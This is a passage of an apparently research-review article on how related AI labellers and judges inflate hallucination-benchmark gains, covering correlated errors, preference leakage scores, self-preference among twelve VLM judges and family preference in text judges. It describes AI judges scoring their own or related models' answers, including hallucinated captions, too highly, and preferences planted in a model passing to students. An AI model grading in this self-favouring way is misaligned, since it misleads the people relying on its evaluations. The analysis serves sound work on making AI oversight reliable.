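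This is probably a smaller problem for a student like Silkie, because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning has the judge score the student's answers thousands of times during training.

**Shared blind spots.** Errors that both the labeller and the judge miss can inflate the relative gain even when the absolute gain is measured correctly. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 60 of a student's 100 answers contain a hallucination, that the labeller and judge can detect 40 of them, and that training removes 20 of those 40. The judge's count falls by half, from 40 to 20, while the true count falls by only a third, from 60 to 40.

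The absolute gain is inflated if training also adds hallucinations that neither the labeller nor the judge can detect. If the student includes more detail and 10 more answers contain such hallucinations, the true number of answers with hallucinations falls from 60 to 50, but the judge still reports a fall from 40 to 20. A false belief that the labeller and judge share can be worse. A judge that overlooked the white-framed clock, as GPT-4V did when labelling, would reward a student for learning to deny that it was there.

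Swapping the judge reveals these errors only if the new judge can detect them. On MMHal-Bench, an unrelated text-only judge would get the same object list and human reference as GPT-4, so it couldn't check the Houston terminal entrance either. The excess gain from such errors could be zero even though both judges' scores are wrong.

### Strong models make many of the same mistakes

Even with the image available, a judge from another company may share more of the labeller's errors than one would hope. The evidence for this comes from text tasks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are:

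$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over questions. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two models that are equally accurate but make unrelated mistakes. Correcting for accuracy is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains.

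The researchers then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). For all nine judges, models whose mistakes were more similar to the judge's own got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65).

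Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, describe how a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. They found that when two models were both wrong on a four-option question, the models chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, but it was also higher between more accurate models.

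Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They grouped the models by capability and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more capable groups. This is a correlation on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish the cause or show that the trend holds for image descriptions. But it is evidence against assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes.

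Recent judges fit the pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of text responses. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert this into an effective number of judges:

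$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. Three judges at 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Among all six frontier judges in the study, errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with small open models (correlation 0.07). But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so using one as the second judge would break the requirement of comparable skill. A second judge as strong as the original probably makes some of the same errors, which makes the excess gain too small, while a much weaker one may miss real improvement, which makes the excess gain too large.

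### When the interaction misleads

A positive interaction doesn't have to mean favouritism. The judges may differ in how strongly their scores respond to quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, include this in a regression that predicts a judge's score from an independent quality score, in their case the average of three human ratings. Leaving out a term for the aspect of quality being scored, the model is

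$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F[\text{same family}] + \epsilon$$

$S$ is the human score, $\alpha$ is a constant, $\delta_j$ is the judge's general tendency to score high, and $\beta_j$ is its sensitivity to quality. $\gamma_j$ is the bonus for the judge's own answers, $\lambda_F$ is the bonus for answers from other models in its family, and $\epsilon$ is random error.

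If we set both bonuses to zero, the interaction in the crossed design becomes $(\beta_A - \beta_B)(S_{M_A} - S_{M_B})$. Suppose $M_A$ really is better than $M_B$ by 0.2, judge A's sensitivity is 1.5 and judge B's is 0.5. The interaction is then 0.2 without any favouritism.

The invented example at the start of this section escapes that explanation because its judges disagree about the order. Judge A puts $M_A$ ahead and judge B puts $M_B$ ahead, which can't happen if both are simply tracking the same quality with different sensitivity. There is a general rule behind this, which *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives in its discussion of measurement theory. If the lines on a plot of the interaction don't cross, some order-preserving rescaling of the values will remove it. If the order reverses, no such rescaling will. (This applies to the four averages.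 Rescaling individual 0-to-6 ratings before averaging could still change which student comes out ahead.)

A reversal can also be legitimate. Suppose judge A is good at detecting miscounts and judge B at detecting wrong colours, and each labeller has the same strength as the judge from its family. $M_A$ then learns to count and $M_B$ learns to name colours, so each judge mostly detects the improvement its own family taught. The interaction is positive even though both gains are real.

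Research on self-preference has had the same difficulty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may always be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers to separate legitimate from harmful self-preference, and finds that harmful self-preference persists particularly where the judge itself gets the task wrong. For image descriptions, the equivalent check is for people to inspect the answers on which the two judges disagree.

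Human scores don't fully isolate self-bias either. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge prefers long answers and the human raters don't, their regression can count that preference as self-bias, or fail to detect self-bias when the judge's own answers are short.

An interaction of zero is also ambiguous, as an experiment on sales pitches shows most clearly. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the results as a crossed design in which the same five models were both writers and judges. Judges chose text from their own model only 1.9 percentage points more often than the other effects predicted (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Yet every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones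 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

A crossed design treats a preference like that as quality. If feedback from both families makes a VLM write more like a language model, and both judges reward the change, the extra points go into $b_M$ and cancel out of the interaction, but they remain in the gain under either judge. These points don't depend on which family did the labelling, so they aren't circular inflation, but they don't reflect a reduction in hallucination either.

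Opposite biases can cancel too. If judge A adds 0.2 to its relative's score and judge B subtracts 0.2 from its own relative's, the interaction is zero. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found opposite biases in practice, with GPT-4o overrating its own answers and Llama 3 8B underrating its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant average self-preference among ten judges, but large differences between judges.

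Finally, a small study may miss the effect. Żatuchin estimates that the five-by-five design had an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 3.4 percentage points, so it provides little evidence about smaller ones. The more common error is probably overconfidence in a positive result. When Żatuchin treated all 21,828 choices as independent, the own-model preference looked highly significant ($z = 3.9$). But a test that shuffled which judge counted as each writer's "own" gave $p = 0.14$, because results varied between writer-judge pairings about four times as much as random choices could explain.

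The same problem is more severe with two students and two judges. There are only two ways to match them up, so the shuffling test can never give a p-value below 0.5. Resampling the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench can show whether an interaction would hold up on similar questions for these students and judges, but not whether a second student trained on family A's feedback would get the same bonus. Adding models helps with this far more than adding questions does. In Żatuchin's calculations, going from 200 to 3,000 choices per pairing raised the chance of detecting a five-point preference from 66% to 85%. Going from five models to eight achieved about the same without any extra choices per pairing.

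## How much related judges inflate scores in controlled text experiments

Published experiments have measured circular inflation under controlled conditions in text models, but apparently not in vision-language students. Most of these measurements come from *Preference Leakage*, which Li, Sun and colleagues released in February 2025 and revised for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. It uses the crossed design described above, with more models.

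Li, Sun and colleagues had three labellers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B separately on each set of answers and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B, so the three students built on each base model differed only in which labeller wrote their training text. Each labeller then served as a judge, picking the better of two students' answers to the same question. The questions came from Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions, with ties allowed) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions, with a correction that reduces the effect of answer length).

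### The preference leakage score

Let $w_J(M)$ be the percentage of comparisons that student $M$ wins when $J$ is the judge, and let $\bar w(M)$ be the average of that percentage over judges A and B. $M_A$ is again the student that learned from A, and $M_B$ the one that learned from B. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_A(M_A) - \bar w(M_A)}{\bar w(M_A)} + \frac{w_B(M_B) - \bar w(M_B)}{\bar w(M_B)}\right)$$

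Each fraction is a student's score from its own labeller minus its average score from the two judges, divided by that average.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that $M_A$ wins 60% of comparisons under judge A and 40% under judge B. With no ties, $M_B$ wins 40% under A and 60% under B. Both students average 50%, so both fractions are (60 − 50)/50 and the score is 20%. The interaction $I$ is 40 percentage points because it counts the judges' 20-point disagreement once for each student.

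When two students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is the gap between the two judges' win rates in percentage points. If one student is much better, the same gap gives a higher score. For example, if $M_A$ wins 90% of comparisons under judge A and 70% under judge B, the gap is 20 points but the score is 31%.

Ties also raise the score because they lower the win rates in its denominators. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 18.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 28.7% on Arena-Hard. Ties account for much of this difference, though Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's harder questions or different mix of topics may explain it. Counting each tie as half a win for each student lowers the Arena-Hard score to 17.7%, close to the AlpacaEval 2.0 score. For the Qwen students, the same change lowers the Arena-Hard score from 37.1% to 25.6%, still above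 the 18.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Which judges favoured their own students

The revised study added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives six pairs. These scores are averages over the two benchmarks:

| The two labellers, who also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
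| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The 23.6% in the top row, the study's best-known figure, combines the biases of two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, and Gemini's was probably larger. Llama 3.3 had trained neither of the students in that comparison, so its verdicts give a rough neutral baseline. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 49.5% of comparisons when Llama judged, 55.1% when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged. GPT-4o therefore scored its own student 5.6 points higher than Llama did, and Gemini scored its own 12.7 points higher. The gaps were nearly the same for the Qwen students (5.4 and 13.1 points).

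A small human check suggests the same thing. Li, Sun and colleagues had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions and took the majority vote. The annotators chose GPT-4o's student over Gemini's 53% of the time. On the same questions, GPT-4o as judge chose its own student 58.4% of the time, and Gemini as judge chose GPT-4o's student 40.2% of the time. With only 100 questions, the human figure could be off by about ten points either way, so it is decent evidence that Gemini was biased and very weak evidence about GPT-4o. The preference leakage score measures how far two judges disagree in their own students' favour. It includes no human standard, so it can't show which judge is closer to the truth.

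The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama also doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o was unbiased. GPT-4o's Mistral student won almost the same share of the AlpacaEval comparisons under both judges, 61.6% under GPT-4o and 60.3% under Llama. Li, Sun and colleagues originally attributed this to a bias in GPT-4o towards Llama's text, an advantage that Llama's students inherit. They noted that GPT-4 had preferred Llama 2 to other models in 79.5% of an earlier set of comparisons, while people had preferred it in 73.6%. If that's right, GPT-4o favoured both its own student and Llama's.

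Alternatively, Llama and GPT-4o may favor similar answers. In that case Llama isn't neutral in the comparison with Gemini, and the 5.6 points understate GPT-4o's bias. Either way, if a GPT-labelled student's score doesn't change under a Llama judge, that is weaker evidence against bias than it seems.

The main results held up when Li, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, and they found leakage in Chinese as well as English. But the scores depended a good deal on the judges' instructions. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the GPT-4o and Gemini score for Mistral fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard. Most of the experiments below used only this pair of Mistral students, and since rewording alone changed a score by ten points, differences of a few points between experiments may not mean much.

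### How close the link has to be

To test weaker links, Li, Sun and colleagues kept GPT-4o and Gemini at the two ends and varied what lay between labeller and judge.

| Link between labeller and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
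| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

To test inheritance, a Mistral student that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new Mistral student, and the model that had taught the first student judged the second. The extra generation barely reduced the leakage, even when the prompts were new. Judges can inherit preferences too. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, found that a judge trained on a stronger model's evaluations learns a biased preference for that model's responses. An open judge may therefore favour GPT responses even if another company released it.

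In the same-series condition, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged student models that had learned from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the different-series condition, the judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li, Sun and colleagues say the score dropped to 2.8% because of differences in architecture and training data, but the older judges were also weaker. When a judge picks partly at random, every win rate moves toward 50%, which lowers the score even if the judge's underlying preference is unchanged.

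Silkie, which used GPT-4V as labeller and GPT-4 as judge, is probably closest to the same-series condition. Neither same-family condition tested a judge much newer and stronger than the labeller, so the 2.8% may not apply to the more recent practice of using GPT-5 to score a student trained on GPT-4V's labels.

### Ranking answers and writing them

Hallucination training mostly uses DPO, so the comparison of training methods matters most here. The average score was 23.6% for SFT and 5.2% for DPO (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0). It was −2.7% when the student was given four of the labeller's answers as examples in its prompt instead of being trained.

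The DPO and SFT students differed in more than their loss function. For the DPO students, Li, Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on data they describe as human-written, then sampled two of its answers to each prompt and asked GPT-4o or Gemini which was better. The DPO students therefore trained on text that the labeller had judged but not written, while the SFT students trained only on text that the labeller had written. The researchers also instructed the labeller to solve each question itself first and to ignore the length of the answers, which may have removed some of the bias that a cruder prompt would pass on.

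Li, Sun and colleagues explain the lower score with previous evidence that training on pairs leads to less memorisation than SFT. A simpler explanation, given earlier for ranking-only feedback, is that a student can't copy phrasing it has never seen.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it has no condition in which the labeller writes the chosen answers and the student trains on them with DPO. The 5.2% therefore applies only to feedback in which the labeller ranks answers, and it comes from one pair of Mistral students. Rewording the judges' instructions produced a larger change on Arena-Hard.

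### Student size, data share and question type

Smaller students tended to show somewhat more leakage. With GPT-4o and Gemini as labellers, the average leakage score fell from 26.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 student to 23.4% for an 8-billion one, and from 31.8% to 25.6% between Qwen 3 students of 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. But the highest score of all (35.4%) came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 student, and two smaller students in that series scored about 31%. Li, Sun and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2025, but they had compared only Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, so they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of model family. They now suggest that a small model learns mainly the surface features that recur throughout its training text, such as formatting. Hallucination researchers often use students of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and these results don't suggest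 that students of that size are immune.

Li, Sun and colleagues replaced part of the labeller's text with human-written answers or with answers from a mixture of other models, keeping the total at 30,000. Leakage rose roughly in proportion to the labeller's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. A VLM paper that reports 10% GPT-written training text probably has less leakage than one that reports 100%, but it may still have some.

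The type of question made a larger difference. The 2025 version reports these scores, using GPT-4o to sort the questions:

| Question type | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7% |
| Business | 16.5% |
| Daily life | 17.2% |
| Science | 17.3% |
| Writing | 21.0% |
| Other | 23.8% |
| Programming | 31.4% |

Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that leakage is worse for subjective questions. Mathematics and writing fit that account, but programming doesn't fit it very well, because one can often run a program to see whether it works. The judges, however, compared the answers as text. Leakage may depend on whether the judge has a definite answer to check against, rather than on whether one exists.

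They also sorted the judges' explanations by the qualities mentioned. Leakage was 29.2% where the judge cited factual accuracy, in the middle of a narrow range from 27.9% (completeness) to 32.4% (fairness and responsibility). So judges that cited accuracy weren't noticeably less biased, which is discouraging for hallucination benchmarks that rely on telling the judge to assess only accuracy.

### Evidence from leaderboards and newer judges

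The evidence from public leaderboards is much weaker. Li, Sun and colleagues compared model rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 is the judge, with rankings on LMArena, where people vote. Three sizes of Vicuna, an open model trained on text from OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher under GPT-4. The GPT-4 preview itself ranked one place higher. The Vicuna gains total four places on a list of 41 models, and the two leaderboards use different questions as well as different judges. We'd expect leakage to shift rankings in this direction, but a shift this small could easily have another cause.

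A test with newer models found no consistent effect. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter text models, Qwen3 and Granite 4.1, to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training data. If Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a judge, favoured models trained on its predecessor's data, its scores should have risen relative to those of another judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to the full 3,800. Of the fourteen changes measured, seven for each trained model, three were clearly in that direction and six were clearly in the opposite one. On correctness, Claude's scores rose by 0.109 relative to GPT's for the Qwen model and fell by 0.053 for the Granite model.

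This is weaker evidence against leakage than it may look. Both the small and the large training sets consisted entirely of Claude's text, so a student that picked up Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples would show no further change. DeShong and colleagues did not train a student on GPT's text, so a crossed comparison isn't possible. They describe GPT-6.1 Sol as an imperfect control because its scores were unusual on several measures, and they had no expert ratings. Their result is compatible with either no leakage or the modest leakage that Li, Sun and colleagues found between models of the same series.

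### What this implies for hallucination training

These results come from text experiments, so applying them to VLMs is an inference. The closest direct evidence covers other parts of the problem. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examines multimodal judges scoring their own captions, not the answers of student models they trained. Two other studies show that preferences can pass between VLMs during training, but neither had a judge score the student models.

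In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model with a planted preference, such as for owls, chose among eight nearly identical versions of each training photograph. The human-written captions stayed fixed. Students trained on the chosen images still picked up the preference in all four VLMs tested. The labeller contributed only its choices, so ranking-only feedback can't be assumed harmless. But in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), some preferences barely reached the student even though the teacher held them strongly.

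With that caution, ranking-only feedback should still leak less than text the labeller wrote. RLAIF-V, whose labeller ranked the student's own samples, most resembles the DPO condition that scored 5.2%. Silkie matches that condition less closely, because GPT-4V ranked its own answers among the others, and they usually won. A system that pairs a GPT-written chosen answer with the student's own rejected one may behave more like the SFT condition, even though it uses DPO. In the experiment by Amirloo and colleagues, GPT-4V's wording helped mainly under the text-only judge, which fits this expectation.

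Short factual answers checked against a reference should also leak less than long descriptions. A student asked whether the jam on a slice of toast is strawberry has little room to show a style, and the judge can mostly score the answer by comparing it with the reference. When asked to describe a whole scene, the student chooses the order, the tone and how much to include. MMHal-Bench contains both kinds of question, so an average over all 96 could hide leakage concentrated in the longer answers.

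Long descriptions can also raise scores in a way that looks like leakage. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that VLM judges often prefer the more informative answer even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image. This preference doesn't depend on a family link, so any gain it produces is inflated but not circular.

The percentages above can't be converted into points on a hallucination benchmark, so subtracting 5.2% or 23.6% from a published gain would be meaningless. A score of 5.2% means roughly that two judges differ by five percentage points in how often they prefer one student to another, if the students are about equally good and ties are rare. On MMHal-Bench, the judge instead rates one answer at a time from 0 to 6. A slight preference can decide a close comparison but still be too weak to change a rating from 3 to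 4. It could also move many borderline answers from 2 to 3, raising the mean score and lowering the reported hallucination rate.

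## Whether multimodal judges favour their own family

When a vision-language judge gives its own family's answers higher scores, the judge may be biased or the answers may be better. GPT-4V's average of 4.70 for its own responses in VLFeedback could reflect either or both. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4V slightly favoured its own answers, while Gemini scored different models' answers similarly. They linked GPT-4V's preference to its emphasis on privacy, which led to higher scores on privacy-related questions. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that more recent multimodal judges also tend to score their own outputs higher. Both comparisons relied on the judges' raw scores, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better answers.

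To measure a judge's favouritism, researchers need an estimate of answer quality that doesn't come from that judge. They can get one from people or from other judges scoring the same answers.

### How Philautia-Eval separates preference from quality

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues had twelve VLMs each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, three generations of LLaVA and several other small open models. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, including its own, from 0 to 100 for how accurately and completely the caption covered the important content. They scored every caption twice, once with ten human-written captions per photograph as references and once with the photograph alone, producing 1,296,000 scores in all.

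Averaging over photographs gives a table with a row for each captioning model and a column for each judge. The method, called Philautia-Eval, standardises this table twice. If $\Phi_{ij}$ is the average score that judge $j$ gives to model $i$'s captions, the two steps are

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - m_j}{s_j} \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \tilde\Phi_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - m'_i}{s'_i}$$

where $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of judge $j$'s column, and $m'_i$ and $s'_i$ are those of model $i$'s row after the first step. The first step removes differences in how generously and how widely the judges score. These were large: DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.819 (on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and Molmo gave 0.490. The second step removes differences in quality, as measured by all the judges together.

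Here is an invented example with three models. Each cell shows the raw score, the value after the first step and the final value.

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 → 1.22 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.71 → −1.37 | 0.80 → 1.41 → 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.80 → 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.71 → 1.22 | 0.50 → −0.71 → −1.22 |
| Model C | 0.70 → −1.22 → −0.37 | 0.20 → −1.41 → −1.00 | 0.50 → −0.71 → 1.37 |

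Model C gives its own captions a raw score of 0.50. Judge C's column has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the score becomes −0.71. Model C's row then has a mean of −1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so −0.71 becomes 1.37. Koyama and colleagues call these diagonal values philautia scores. A positive score means a model rates its own captions higher than the judges do on average.

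Judge C is the most biased of the three, although the raw scores alone would have suggested judge A. Judge A gives its own captions 0.90, the highest score in the table, but the other judges also put model A's captions first or joint first, so its philautia score is only 0.37. Judge C scores its own captions no higher than model B's, but this still shows more bias, because the other two judges put model C's captions clearly last.

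### Self-preference among the twelve models

All twelve philautia scores were positive, both with and without references. If the judges had no self-preference, each score would be about as likely to be negative as positive, and twelve positive scores would be roughly a 1-in-4,000 event. This is good evidence that self-preference is common among VLMs. These are the scores for some of the models:

| Model | With references | Without references |
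|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

It's much harder to say how strong the preference is. With twelve judges, a score can't exceed $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.32, which it reaches when eleven judges agree exactly and one rates the captions higher. InternVL2.5's 3.02 is close to that maximum, so most of the disagreement about its captions came from InternVL2.5 itself, but the disagreement could still be small. If eleven judges had a value of 0 for some model after the first step, the twelfth would end up with 3.32 whether its value was 0.01 or 1.00.

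This makes the effect of references difficult to interpret. GPT-4o's score was lower with references, as we might expect if they reduce favouritism by giving every judge the same standard, but Gemini's was higher. References could have made Gemini more biased, or they could have brought the other judges closer together, so that a smaller absolute preference produced a larger standardised one.

GPT-4o's low score is mildly reassuring for hallucination benchmarks, since so many of them use GPT judges. But one unusual judge can distort another model's score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions extremely low (−3.25), which widened the spread of ratings for those captions. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. GPT-4o's score may have been lowered in a similar way, because DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured its captions, which would make GPT-4o's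 own preference for them stand out less.

Self-preference can lead a judge to give high scores to its own hallucinated captions. Gemini described some wood in a photograph as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored the caption below their usual averages, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761. DeepSeek-VL2 gave 0.940 to its own caption that mistook a bow for a blowgun. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. A plausible explanation is that a model that misreads a photograph when describing it will often misread it again when judging. Kim and colleagues described the same mechanism in text models.

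### Preferences between related models

Four of the twelve models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) use a language model from the Qwen line, although different developers built them. Nine of the twelve scores that these models gave one another's captions were positive, the second-highest count among all 495 groups of four models. Each row sums to zero, so a positive score on the diagonal makes the rest of the row slightly negative on average, which makes the count more striking than it looks. Checking only developers' names would miss this link.

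LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30) when it judged without references. Koyama and colleagues attribute this to shared components and training data. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the layer that connects its image encoder to its language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions generated by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. This is the study's closest result to preference leakage, but the researchers couldn't test their explanation because they didn't vary the training data.

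GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although they come from different companies. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared alignment standards or circular use of training data may explain this, but they could not check because the training data is undisclosed. DeepSeek-VL2 might therefore share some of GPT-4o's preferences, even though it would seem an independent second judge for a student trained on GPT-4o's feedback.

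All of these results concern short captions. The human references averaged about eleven words, much shorter than the detailed descriptions in many hallucination tests. Koyama and colleagues caution that their findings don't directly extend to visual question answering. They estimated quality entirely from the twelve judges, so a preference that all twelve share would count as quality. (Their proposed remedy, a weighted panel of judges called Pomms, showed much less preference for individual models.) A philautia score can't be converted into points on MMHal-Bench, because the second standardisation discards the size of the disagreement.

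### How large family preference is in text

The best evidence of how much judges favour their own family, in percentage points, comes from the text judges that Awuni and colleagues tested. On average, the four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) got 6.7 percentage points more support from their own judge than from the other families' judges (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. No judge evaluated its own output, so self-preference can't explain the result.

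The Yi judge, for example, gave answers from its own family an average support of 0.497, while the other three judges gave the same answers 0.421. A value of 0.5 means no preference.

Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human verdicts. On the pairs where two annotators agreed, adding their verdict to the regression barely changed the same-family coefficient (from 0.370 to 0.382). However, the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled, so their verdicts could have missed small differences in quality.

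The average same-family advantage of 6.7 points depends on which judges are included, and falls to 3.7 without Qwen. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for Gemma. Awuni and colleagues counted these pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them. In the remaining pairs, the same-family advantage was 21.1 points. This suggests that unstable verdicts can hide a substantial family preference, but it isn't a better estimate of the advantage, because the remaining pairs come disproportionately from the judges least affected by order.

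That study didn't include GPT judges, but *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual text benchmark, did. It measures how much more a judge prefers a related model's responses than human labellers do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points on this measure. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's responses by 5.3 points (95% interval 3.9 to 6.7), although the difference was −6.2 on one criterion. So a newer GPT judge can still favour an older GPT model's text, which is relevant to using GPT-5 to score a student trained on an earlier GPT model's answers.

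Ranking experiments can also show a large effect, but they often can't separate family preference from self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to medical questions. Judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. That figure includes each judge's own answer, for which the difference was 1.22 positions.

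### Studies that found little or no favouritism

Family preference seems to be much smaller when the judge grades short answers against a reference. In *MEMLENS*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on questions about long conversations containing images. Their judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also one of the models tested, so they rescored a sample of 800 answers with GPT-5.4-mini. The two judges agreed on 96.4% of them. Qwen's scores were higher than GPT's by 3.00 percentage points for Qwen-family answers and by 2.70 points for other answers.

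The paper gives the difference between these figures as 0.33 points, but subtraction gives 0.30. Rounding may explain this, because many of the paper's percentages seem to be rounded to one decimal place, with a zero then added. Both figures are far below the 3-point threshold that Ren and colleagues set for practical importance. But the sample can't rule out a small preference. The 95% margin of error is at least 2.6 points in either direction, by a rough calculation from the judges' disagreement rate.

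Human labels also suggest that the Qwen judge is lenient in general. On 484 labelled answers, it accepted 29 that people had rejected and rejected only two that people had accepted. Ren and colleagues found that these errors depended on the type of question, not the model family. For example, the judge often accepted partial matches.

*VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, found a small preference in a much larger sample. A GPT-5.6 model rescored all 11,978 answers that a Gemini judge had scored. Compared with the GPT judge, the Gemini judge favoured Gemini models by 0.88 points. Even a preference that small could affect a close ranking, since the three best models were within 0.9 points of one another in one test condition.

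Longer answers leave more room for preference, and the results for them are mixed. *DistressBench* (2026) had three judges score 25 models on how they supported people in a crisis. Llama 4 Maverick appeared to favour its own family only because it scored all models generously. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and each model's average quality, *DistressBench* found that Maverick's preference for its family was slightly negative (−0.009). The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also tiny (0.012 and −0.004).

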